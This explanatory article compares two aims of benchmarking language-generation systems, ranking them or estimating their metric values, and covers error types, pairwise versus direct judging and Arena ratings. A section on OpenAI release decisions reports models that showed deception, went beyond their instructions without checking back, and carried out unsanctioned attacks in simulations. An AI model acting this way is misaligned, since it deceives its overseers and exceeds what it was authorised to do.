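# Ranking language generation systems or estimating their metric values: how to choose when benchmarking

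## What does it mean to rank systems, and what to estimate their metric values?

Natural language generation is the production of text by computer programs. It includes summarisation, dialogue, image captioning and turning data tables into reports. Most people also count machine translation, but *Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025) explains that some researchers leave it out because a translation program does not have to decide what to say. Large language models now perform all of these tasks. To find out how well, developers and researchers run benchmarks, in which they give several programs the same inputs and grade the resulting texts.

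### Systems, items, metrics and judges

A *system* is any model or program under evaluation that produces text. An *item* is one input in the test set, such as a sentence to translate or a document to summarise, and an output is the text a system returns for that item. A *metric* is a rule that gives an output a numerical score for one quality. *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) collects human judgements from eleven datasets that cover nine qualities, including fluency, correctness, relevance and simplicity. An output can do well on one quality and badly on another. For example, older rule-based systems tend to produce accurate but stilted text, while neural systems tend to produce fluent text that is sometimes false.

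The number can come from a person, who typically rates the text on a five-point scale. It can come from a formula such as BLEU, which began in machine translation and counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference text. Or it can come from a language model acting as *judge*, often with a rubric that lists scoring levels and the criteria for each. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics throughout the period. The share using language-model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked their language-model judge against people.

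Grading free text is harder than grading multiple choice because many different outputs are acceptable. A sentence has several good translations, and a remark in conversation has many sensible replies with different meanings. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formalises grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. For most questions, nobody can list the whole set. Multiple choice avoids this problem by showing the system one correct answer among some wrong ones, but the system then only has to recognise the correct answer, not produce it. On hard mathematics questions, Chandak and colleagues measured how well several ways of grading one model agreed with a rule-based check of its free answers, using Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple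 choice reached 0.26 and overstated the model's accuracy. A large language model that judged answers without a reference reached 0.72, and the same judge reached 0.98 when given the correct answer.

That last figure depends on having a correct answer to give the judge. Summaries and letters have no such answer, so the figure depends partly on the judge's own standard of what is good enough.

### Order, difference and level

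*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to decide what a test is for before they run it, because the purpose affects the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the reporting. An evaluator with several systems and one metric might want to know four things.

All four rest on the *metric value*, or *level*, of each system, which is its true average on the metric over all the inputs that the benchmark stands for. μ(A) denotes the level of system A. An evaluator can't observe μ(A) directly, only a *score*, the average of the metric over the n items in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions, so the score estimates the level with some error. *New Report*, an overview that the US National Institute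 of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, similarly separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of questions like them. Some pairs of models in its data differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not in accuracy across the wider universe.

In terms of levels, the four targets are:

- the best system, which is the one with the largest μ;
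- the *ranking*, or order, which gives rank 1 to the largest μ, rank 2 to the next, and so on;
- the *difference* between two systems, δ(A, B) = μ(A) − μ(B);
- the level μ of each system, on each metric.

*What are the best systems?* (2022) defines a ranking of N systems as a permutation, so the result of ranking five systems is one of 5! = 120 possible orders. Estimating the differences between the systems' metric values requires N − 1 separate numbers, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C determine the gap from A to C. Estimating the values themselves requires N numbers for every metric.

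Each target can be computed from the one below it in the list. Subtracting levels gives differences, the signs of the differences give the order, and the top of the order is the best system. None of these steps can be reversed without more information. Adding seven points to every level leaves the differences unchanged, resizing the gaps without letting any system overtake another leaves the order unchanged, and reordering the systems below first place leaves the winner unchanged. If one level, μ(A), is known from another source, the differences determine every other μ, but the order alone would not. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, a study of how far evaluators can shrink a test set, also treats the best model, the full ranking and model quality as separate objectives, each with its own reliability check.

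Suppose two systems write replies to customers, and a metric gives 1 to an acceptable reply and 0 to any other. System A's replies are acceptable on 80% of inputs and system B's on 76%. A ranking places A first and B second. A report of the difference puts A ahead by 4 percentage points. A report of levels gives 80% for A and 76% for B, and a reader needs the levels to work out that A fails on one input in five.

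Now suppose the levels were 20% and 16%. The ranking and the difference would stay the same, although A would now fail on four out of five inputs. If the levels were 80% and 20%, the ranking would again be the same, but the difference would be 60 points.

The judging method can cause this loss from the start. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two outputs for the same item and picks the better one. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a judgement can put one output above the other but cannot record that both are bad. *Direct scoring*, in which the judge gives a single output a number on a fixed scale, can record this. Ratings computed from many pairwise comparisons, such as Bradley–Terry ratings, still place systems only in relation to each other.

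### Random error and bias

Two kinds of error make a score differ from a level. *Random error* comes from chance, mainly in which items are in the test set and in what a system writes when it gets the same input twice. It shrinks as the number of items grows. For a metric that takes only the values 0 and 1, Miller gives its typical size, the standard error, as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items, so quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error.

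A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from a score and its standard error. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and if the evaluation were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Suppose A and B score 80% and 76% on the same 500 items. The 95% interval is 76.5% to 83.5% for A and 72.3% to 79.7% for B. If the two systems had answered separate sets of 500 items, the interval for the difference would be −1.1 to 9.1 points, so B could still be the better system.

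Evaluators often skip this step. According to Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, the dominant practice is to publish one accuracy figure per model and call the model with the higher figure better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

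*Bias* is error that does not shrink as more items are added. In the simplest case, a lenient judge adds ten points to every system's score. A then scores around 90% and B around 86%, and even a million test items would only bring the scores closer to those wrong figures.

The difference, however, is still 4 points. To see why, write each score as a sum of four parts:

score(A) = μ(A) + b + c(A) + e(A)

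Here b is error that all systems share, c(A) is bias that affects A in particular, and e(A) is random error peculiar to A. Subtract the same expression for B:

score(A) − score(B) = δ(A, B) + [c(A) − c(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

The shared error b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Each score is still off by ten points, but the difference between the systems and their order are unaffected. Only error common to both systems cancels. If the judge also gives B six extra points for its style, B wrongly comes out two points ahead of A, and testing on more items will make that result look more certain.

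Shared error can also be random. An unusually hard draw of items lowers the scores of both A and B, which is why it helps to test them on the same items. Miller's formula for paired scores subtracts the error that the two systems share. If the item-by-item results of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference on 500 items narrows from between −1.1 and 9.1 points to between 0.4 and 7.6, and A's lead becomes statistically significant by the usual standard. The intervals for each system's own score stay as wide as before.

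Educational and psychological testing has long made this distinction. Generalizability theory, a framework that splits the variation in scores by its sources, uses the term *relative error* for anything that can change one school's or pupil's standing relative to another, and *absolute error* for anything that can move a score relative to a fixed threshold. Jorgensen and Jak (2026) explain in *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* that a questionnaire item that raises every school's result adds to the absolute error but does not change the rank order.

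Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to complete tasks in several steps. Stripped to systems and items, their two reliability coefficients look like this, with V for variance:

reliability of the ranking = V(systems) / [V(systems) + V(rest)/n]

reliability of the scores = V(systems) / [V(systems) + V(items)/n + V(rest)/n]

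V(items) is the variation in difficulty that affects all systems equally, and V(rest) is the variation from everything that affects them unequally, including noise. The lower formula has an extra term in its denominator for V(items), so scores can never be more reliable than the ranking. That term can be large. In one analysis by Hardy and colleagues of SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, differences in task difficulty made up about 23% of the variation in results, and differences between the underlying models about 1%. Across nine benchmarks, they found that scores were consistently less reliable than rankings, and for several benchmarks score reliability stayed near zero even as adding tasks made the ranking more reliable.

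These coefficients measure error relative to the spread among the systems under test, so a group of nearly equal systems will get a low coefficient even if every score is within a point of the truth. An evaluator who wants to know the error in points needs a different measure.

### Agreement between orders, and distance from levels

*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so if two rankings of them differ only in the order of two neighbours, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Researchers commonly use tau to check an automatic metric against human judgement, as *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language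 Generation* (2022) notes.

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between estimated and true metric values. It is in the same units as the metric, so an error of 3 on a percentage scale means the estimates are off by three percentage points on average.

Some studies measure both how accurately scores are estimated and how accurately they are ranked. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tries to forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions before anyone runs the test. It reports the mean absolute error of the forecast scores and the share of pairs that the forecasts order correctly. The order was easier to forecast than the scores, but each pair consisted of two subsets of a benchmark for the same model, not two competing systems.

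With two systems, tau can only be 1 or −1, which makes the contrast easy to see. Here are three possible results for A and B, whose true levels are 80% and 76%.

| Scores | Order | Difference (A − B) | Kendall's tau | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 86% | A first | 4 points | 1 | 10 points |
| A 78%, B 79% | B first | −1 point | −1 | 2.5 points |
| A 81%, B 75% | A first | 6 points | 1 | 1 point |

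The lenient judge in the top row ranks the two systems correctly and gets the difference between their scores right, but both scores are far from the true values. The scores in the middle row are four times closer to the true values on average, but they rank the wrong system first.

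## Which decisions need only a ranking, and which need metric values?

A team that must pick and use one of several systems that cost the same only needs to know which is best. Once it knows that, the systems' metric values could not change its choice. Mistakes also do little harm when the systems are close, because a team that picks the second-best system loses only the difference between it and the best.

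Some decisions depend on more than which system ranks first. A company that sends requests to a backup when its first choice is down needs to know which system ranks second. A laboratory that can afford human testing for only three of twenty candidates needs to know the top three. A ranking is enough in all these cases because some system will be used whatever the results. It isn't enough if the decision could be to use none of them, because a system can rank first even when all of them are bad.

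Deciding whether to pay more for a better system requires knowing the difference between the two systems' metric values. Suppose that, of the two customer-reply systems from the previous section, A costs more than B. A's replies are acceptable on 80% of inputs and B's on 76%, so over 100,000 replies A produces 4,000 fewer bad ones. If rewriting a bad reply takes $2 of an employee's time, A saves $8,000, and it is worth paying up to that much more for it. The saving would be the same if the systems scored 20% and 16%. The values themselves matter only if some percentage points are worth more than others. For example, a rise from 96% to 100% might let the company stop checking replies, which is worth far more than the rise from 76% to 80%.

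Other decisions depend on how often a system fails, and so require its level:

- releasing a system only if it meets a fixed bar;
- deciding how many people to hire to check its outputs;
- forecasting how much harm it will do at a given volume.

The last two require multiplication. If a system writes 50,000 summaries a month, 6% of them are faulty, and one in 50 faulty summaries leads a reader to a wrong decision, the forecast is 60 wrong decisions a month.

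### A winner that fails

A publisher wants a system to summarise documents, and will accept claims that the source document doesn't support in at most 2% of the summaries. Three systems, X, Y and Z, make such claims in 6%, 9% and 12% of their summaries. X ranks first, but its rate is three times the limit, so the publisher needs the metric values to see that none of the three is acceptable.

The publisher could still use X if people checked enough of its summaries. If reviewers read a random share f of the summaries and correct 90% of the faulty ones they read, a summariser with error rate r just meets the limit when r(1 − 0.9f) = 2%.

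| Summariser | Error rate | Faulty summaries a month | Share to review | Summaries to review a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6% | 3,000 | 74% | about 37,000 |
| Y | 9% | 4,500 | 86% | about 43,200 |
| Z | 12% | 6,000 | 93% | about 46,300 |

If the error rates were 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.2%, the ranking would be the same, but all three summarisers would pass without review and the publisher could buy the cheapest.

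Measurement errors that preserve the ranking can also reverse a decision of this kind. An automatic judge that misses two out of every three faulty summaries would give X, Y and Z error rates of 2%, 3% and 4%. The ranking is correct, but X now appears to meet the limit. Chance can mislead the publisher too, because the limit applies to the true error rate, not the one measured in a test. A summariser with 9 faulty summaries in a test of 500 has a measured error rate of 1.8%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 3.0%.

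Now suppose the developers revise all three systems to reduce unsupported statements. One way is to make a summariser write less, but it may then leave out things the reader needs. The publisher therefore adds a second metric, the average share of a document's key points that the summary covers, and sets a minimum of 85%.

| Revised summariser | Unsupported statements (at most 2%) | Key points covered (at least 85%) | Meets both bars |
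|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0% | 70% | No |
| Y | 1.8% | 88% | Yes |
| Z | 4.0% | 95% | No |

X is first on one metric and last on the other, Z is the reverse, and Y is second on both. All three have an average rank of 2, so the two rankings give no reason to prefer any of them. The metric values show that only Y is acceptable. If Y's error rate were 2.5%, neither ranking would change, but the publisher would have no acceptable system to buy. A weighted total of the two metrics could also favor an unacceptable system, because high coverage could make up for too many unsupported statements.

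### What practitioners use benchmarks for

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Eight worked in research, eight in or around product development (including a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist) and three in policy.

All of the participants used benchmarks to compare models with each other, and few treated a score as a sign of how good a model was in absolute terms. When the team labelled transcript passages by topic, it used the label for standardised comparisons of two models 18 times and the label for deciding whether to use a model based on a benchmark 3 times.

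The researchers were mostly content with this. In their field, a method counts as progress if it beats earlier methods, and one team leader said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. A ranking is enough to decide whether a method beats earlier ones.

People in product and policy usually wanted more than a ranking. A policy researcher said that informing policy requires understanding "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. A research scientist who builds safety tests for a company got "very nervous" when colleagues called a model launchable based on a benchmark. The same scientist rarely reported a single number, because one metric often rises while another falls.

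Bad results carried more weight than good ones. Developers could go back to look for a mistake after a drop in scores, and a very poor result could end a project, but a high score did not guarantee release. This makes sense because a developer needs only a comparison to reject a new version that does worse than the old one on the same test, while approving it requires knowing that it is good enough.

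However, metric values alone would not have satisfied these practitioners, because their main complaint was that public benchmarks tested something other than the intended use. One doctoral student working on medical models had found that multiple-choice results did not reflect performance in the clinic. A precise estimate doesn't help if the benchmark represents the wrong inputs. Some participants built tests around their own users, and others checked outputs by hand.

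The interviews can't show how common any of these views is, because they covered only nineteen people, recruited partly through professional contacts and partly through referrals from other participants. Sixteen were men, and few had rejected benchmarks altogether. The interviews are better evidence of why people in different jobs want different things from the same score.

### Compass and certificate

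Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote the study, later developed this split into an argument in *Compass and certificate* (2026). Koyejo holds that people who attack benchmarks and people who defend them are often talking about different uses. A benchmark works as a compass when it helps a developer find the direction of improvement, and as a certificate when it justifies trusting a system in a particular setting. A good compass can be a poor certificate, because changing the test sometimes moves every system's score without changing their order. Koyejo adds that training aimed at a test can distort the order as well.

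The distinction comes from research on evaluating public programmes. In 1967 Michael Scriven separated *formative* evaluation, done during development to improve something, from *summative* evaluation, done at the end to judge whether it works. For example, a quiz halfway through a course that helps the teacher decide what to explain again is formative, while the final exam is summative.

Formative uses tend to need an order or a difference, and summative uses tend to need a level, but the match is loose. Koyejo separates who acts on a score, the builder or an outside decision-maker, from whether they read it as a direction or as a level. Problems arise when an outsider treats first place on a leaderboard as proof that a system is fit for use, as the publisher would by buying X, or when a builder turns an internal development score into a pass mark without checking that the score is suitable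 for that purpose.

The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. A developer who misreads a formative result wastes a training run on an improvement that isn't real, but they chose that risk and can recover from it. When a system passes a summative test it should have failed, the mistake usually harms users who had no part in the testing. Chasing a bad benchmark during development can also shape a product that later harms people, but Koyejo points out that this harm can happen only if someone decides to release the product.

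Regulators are in the hardest position because they often have to act after the harm or demand public evidence before release, and companies will optimise against whatever threshold the rule sets. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a small pilot instead. Koyejo notes that certificates exist in narrow fields such as medical devices and aviation, but nobody has a general one for open-ended AI systems.

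### Release decisions at OpenAI

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond its instructions without checking back. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, an advantage that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

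Much of the public evidence about the "bar" is relative, although the word suggests an absolute standard. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify. Kanchwala gives no scores or threshold. OpenAI may have had a fixed limit, a rule against doing worse than the previous version, or a judgement that drew on both, and we can't tell which from these accounts.

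Results for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, show why it matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. After a result of 0%, a successor can only match it or do worse, and "worse than the previous version" could mean 1% or 48%. (This may not have been one of the two evaluations that Jain had in mind.)

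Whether a model passes a rule against getting worse also depends on the choice of test. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The same model was better than its predecessors on one safety test and worse on another. Jackson approves of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private company with money at stake should not decide whether its own model is safe to release. In Koyejo's terms, the builder is issuing the certificate, and outsiders will bear the consequences if it is wrong.

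OpenAI's capability thresholds are closer to an absolute standard. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. Whether a model reaches a threshold depends on what it can do, regardless of whether earlier models could do it too. The requirement to minimize risk is less definite, because "sufficiently" leaves the acceptable level of remaining risk to the company's judgement. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

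OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol that November and rated each model separately in each area of risk. It rated both "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra was "High" for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Someone who knew only that Astra is the more capable model could not work out which thresholds either had crossed.

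On the day OpenAI confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also published guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. That fits Koyejo's view that the general certificate does not exist yet.

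### Is every bar really a comparison?

One could argue that absolute standards are really comparisons. The publisher's 2% limit, for example, may be the error rate of the people who write the summaries now. If so, the publisher could enter their summaries in the test as a fourth system and reject any summariser that ranks below them. Some of the practitioners whom Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted human baselines. One engineer asked what to make of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. Those scores might be too low to rely on, but if people score 60%, the models are doing very well.

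Some requirements need only a ranking. If the publisher requires a system to be "at least as good as our present staff", and the same judge assesses the staff's summaries and the system's on the same test, the publisher needs to know only whether the system did at least as well. Any error the judge makes equally on both cancels out. But if the publisher records the staff's result as "2%" and tests later systems against that number, it needs metric values, and the judge's errors no longer cancel.

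Other thresholds don't depend on a comparison with people or older systems. The publisher's corrections desk may be able to handle only 1,000 complaints a month. If the publisher produces 50,000 summaries a month and every faulty one leads to a complaint, at most 2% of them can be faulty.

A passing standard set relative to the previous version can also loosen over time. Suppose a developer allows each new version's error rate to be up to one percentage point higher than the last version's, to account for noise in the test. The error rate could then rise from 2% to 7% over five versions, all of which would pass.

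Matching a human baseline may not be enough either if the system will produce far more output than the person did. Someone who writes 20 summaries a day with a 2% error rate produces about two faulty ones in a working week. A program with the same error rate ties with that person in a ranking, but if it writes 50,000 summaries a month, 1,000 of them will be faulty.

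## Should judges compare outputs or score them?

After working out whether a decision needs a ranking or metric values, an evaluator must choose whether to ask the judge for pairwise comparisons or direct scores. Scoring seems safer because scores also show which of two outputs is better. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that rearranging data can't add information to it. By that reasoning, an evaluator should never learn more from comparisons than from scores.

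The reasoning fails if people make different mistakes when they compare than when they score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments to test whether they do, in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

The researchers recruited 100 people for each task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They randomly assigned each person to compare or score, and both versions of a task used the same questions. In one task, the scorers estimated the distance in miles between two cities, while the comparers said which of two pairs of cities was further apart.

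To grade both groups the same way, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. A tie counted as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and the relevance of images to a search, had no correct answers, so "error" for those tasks means how often people disagreed with each other.

In the 2014 results, comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on all seven tasks and took less time. The gap was widest for city distances, where comparers were wrong 17% of the time and scorers 46%, with median times of 84 and 305 seconds. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gave different figures for several tasks, and the 2016 journal version kept them. For scored distances, the reported error changed from 46% to 20% and the time from 305 seconds to 144.

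| Task | Errors in 2014 (comparing / scoring) | Revised errors (comparing / scoring) | Revised time in seconds (comparing / scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 144 |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 / 525 |
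| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 |
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 |
| Relevance of images | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 |

Comparing still does better than scoring in the revised figures, but by a smaller margin. People who compared made fewer errors on six of the seven tasks and finished sooner on all seven. They did not make fewer errors on the tagline task, which is the one most like judging generated text. Some of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers, because the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs. The saving could also shrink with longer outputs, since a judge who compares two summaries has to read both.

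### Why converted scores did worse

People usually compare two things directly rather than by scoring each one and subtracting. Someone who doesn't know the distance between San Francisco and Austin may still know that it is greater than the distance between Charlotte and Boston. A scorer also has to decide what the numbers mean and apply them consistently. A judge who becomes stricter over the day will give the same output a lower score in the afternoon than in the morning, but will hold both outputs in a comparison to the same standard.

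Converting scores into comparisons also adds noise. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σc, the gap between two independent scores has an error with standard deviation √2 × σc, or about 1.4σc. Comparisons can therefore beat converted scores even if one comparison is slightly noisier than one score. In the 2015 version of their paper, Shah et al. concluded that a comparison has less noise than a score. In the journal version, they claim only that it has less than √2 times the noise of a score, which is all that the conversion experiment supports.

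The researchers then pooled the answers of five people at a time on three of the tasks to estimate the quantities themselves. Comparing gave more accurate orders than scoring on all three. Kendall's tau with the true order was 0.55 for comparing and 0.09 for scoring on city distances, 0.51 and 0.30 on piano notes, and 0.28 and 0.13 on spelling mistakes. The 0.09 is surprisingly low if scorers put 80% of consecutive distances in the right order. A few wild guesses in miles may be the cause, since they can distort an average of five. Comparing also gave more accurate values on two tasks, while scoring was very slightly ahead on spelling.

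But Shah and colleagues rescaled each set of estimates before measuring those distances, so that the lowest was −1 and the highest was 1. This removed the level and the unit, so the experiment could test whether comparisons can recover the relative spacing of the answers, but not the number of miles.

### Noise per judgement decides

The same paper works out how accurate each method can be in theory. Suppose there are d things to evaluate and n judgements spread evenly among them. Error here means the average squared distance between the estimated and true values, for the best possible estimator facing the hardest set of true values (statisticians call this the minimax error). Then:

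scoring error = σc² × d/n

comparing error = between k₁ × σ² × d/n and k₂ × σ² × d/n

Here σc is the noise in one score and σ is the noise in one comparison. The multipliers k₁ and k₂ depend on how widely the true values are spread relative to the noise, but not on d or n. For both methods, doubling the number of judgements halves the error, and doubling the number of items doubles it. So the method that is better with a thousand judgements is still better with a hundred thousand, and the evaluator can choose between the two by comparing their noise per judgement.

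The theorem is of limited practical use because its bounds are very loose. Under the 2014 formulas, k₂ is at least 400,000 times k₁, so for a wide range of noise levels the theorem doesn't identify the better method. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later improved the lower bounds. The 2014 paper's more useful advice is to run a small pilot of both methods on questions with known answers and see which is less noisy.

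The theorem also assumes that average quality is zero, because comparisons can't reveal it. Even where comparing works better than scoring, it is better at estimating how much the systems differ in quality.

### From comparisons to ratings

The usual way to combine many comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It starts from the odds that one system beats another. If A beats B on 75% of items, the odds are 3 to 1.

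The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Under this assumption one number for each system is enough. Choose any system R as a reference and let p(A) be the odds that A beats R. To get from A to B by way of R, multiply the odds of A beating R by the odds of R beating B:

odds that A beats B = p(A) × 1/p(B) = p(A)/p(B)

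To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves:

P(A beats B) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

Leaderboards usually report logarithms of these strengths because differences are easier to read than ratios. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a system's rating is r = 400 × log₁₀(p) plus a constant such as 1,000. The probability becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^(−(r(A) − r(B))/400)]

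The formula uses only the difference between two systems' ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating leaves that difference unchanged, since (r(A) + 500) − (r(B) + 500) = r(A) − r(B). The predicted win rates also stay the same, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of ratings. Shah and colleagues note that this holds for every model in which the result depends on the difference in quality, and they deal with it by requiring the ratings to add up to zero, a convention that gives no information about how good the systems are.

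Suppose a judge prefers an acceptable reply to an unacceptable one and picks at random when both are acceptable or both are not. The better system's win rate is then 50% plus half the difference between the two acceptance rates. A system with 98% acceptable replies beats one with 70% in 64% of comparisons, and so does a system with 30% against one with 2%. The leaderboard converts a 64% win rate into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 points, in both cases.

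### Arena

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. In a standard battle, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into ratings. It also rescales the ratings to the same range as chess ratings, a step that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes as "a purely cosmetic transformation".

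Rating gaps near the top can be small. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the leaderboards, includes a worked example with votes released in July 2025. The first-placed model had 1,124 points, the second 1,098 and the tenth 1,061. On the Elo scale, those gaps mean users would prefer the first model's answer to the second's about 54% of the time, and to the tenth's about 59% of the time.

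Arena has added several corrections to the basic model:

- Since 2024 it has been able to adjust for style. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, added the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the equation, so that a model gets less credit for votes that these features explain.
- In July 2025 it began to give more weight to battles between models that appear less often, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records. This widened the confidence intervals.
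- In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. Users in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each of these biases.

Next to each rating, Arena now shows a rank and a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. All these changes are meant to make comparisons between models fairer. They don't show how good a model is in absolute terms, and they leave some problems with the ratings unaddressed, including the private testing and selective reporting that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found.

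### When the win rate and the average disagree

Comparisons also discard the size of each win. Suppose systems A and B answer ten items. A's output is 1 point better on seven of them and 10 points worse on the other three. A wins 70% of the comparisons, which is a 147-point Elo lead. But A gains 7 points and loses 30, so its average score is 2.3 points lower than B's.

Which system is better depends on what the points stand for. If the three heavy losses are replies that promise customers refunds the company doesn't owe, the costs add up and the company should use the average. If they are unfunny jokes, the win rate may be a better guide to which system people would rather use. Averaging also treats a 10-point loss as exactly ten times as important as a 1-point gain, which a judge may not have meant. If the heavy losses were worth only 2 points each, A would be ahead on both measures.

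Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, produced this kind of disagreement on purpose. They took six sets of rewritten texts from CEval, a benchmark in which systems reverse the emotional tone of a passage, and made a damaged copy of each by adding long random strings to 5% of the outputs. Then they ranked all twelve sets. For the pairwise ranking, a program rather than a human judge gave each win to the output closer to the correct text. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of ignoring the size of the wins.

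The damage raised the Llama 2 outputs' average edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn an output into the correct text, from 274 to 438. The damaged copy ranked ninth out of twelve by edit distance but fifth in the Bradley–Terry ranking. Losing 5% of its comparisons lowers a system's win rate by at most 5 percentage points, however badly it loses them.

Scores don't have to be this sensitive. A third measure, chrF, counts the character sequences that two texts share and runs from 0 to 100. Damaging the Llama 2 outputs lowered their chrF score from 70.9 to 69.1, and the chrF ranking barely changed. Edit distance, by contrast, has no upper limit, so a few terrible outputs can dominate the average. Evaluators can therefore keep using scores and control how much terrible outputs count by choosing the scale.

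Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that overall scores give more reliable rankings but can underestimate strong systems that make rare, serious errors. Calling this an underestimate assumes that the errors matter less than their effect on the average suggests. In a system that gives medical advice, they would probably matter more.

Their other experiments, on programs that classify text, show a risk in comparing numbers that mean different things. On a dataset of toxic comments, the program that gave the correct answer higher confidence won each comparison. XGBoost, an older method that reported only complete confidence one way or the other, came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking despite having the lowest accuracy of the nine programs (75%). When the researchers rounded every program's answers to yes or no, the pairwise ranking mostly agreed with accuracy, but 88% of comparisons were ties. They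 recommend comparisons when quality is hard to define, as with generated text, and scores when a clear measure exists.

### How machine translation changed its mind

Translation researchers have switched between the two methods more than once. WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, has run a yearly contest between translation systems since 2006. Its judges first scored fluency and accuracy of meaning on five-point scales. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch et al., 2007) found that judges agreed with each other more, and worked faster, when they ranked translations of the same sentence. The organisers dropped the five-point scales the next year.

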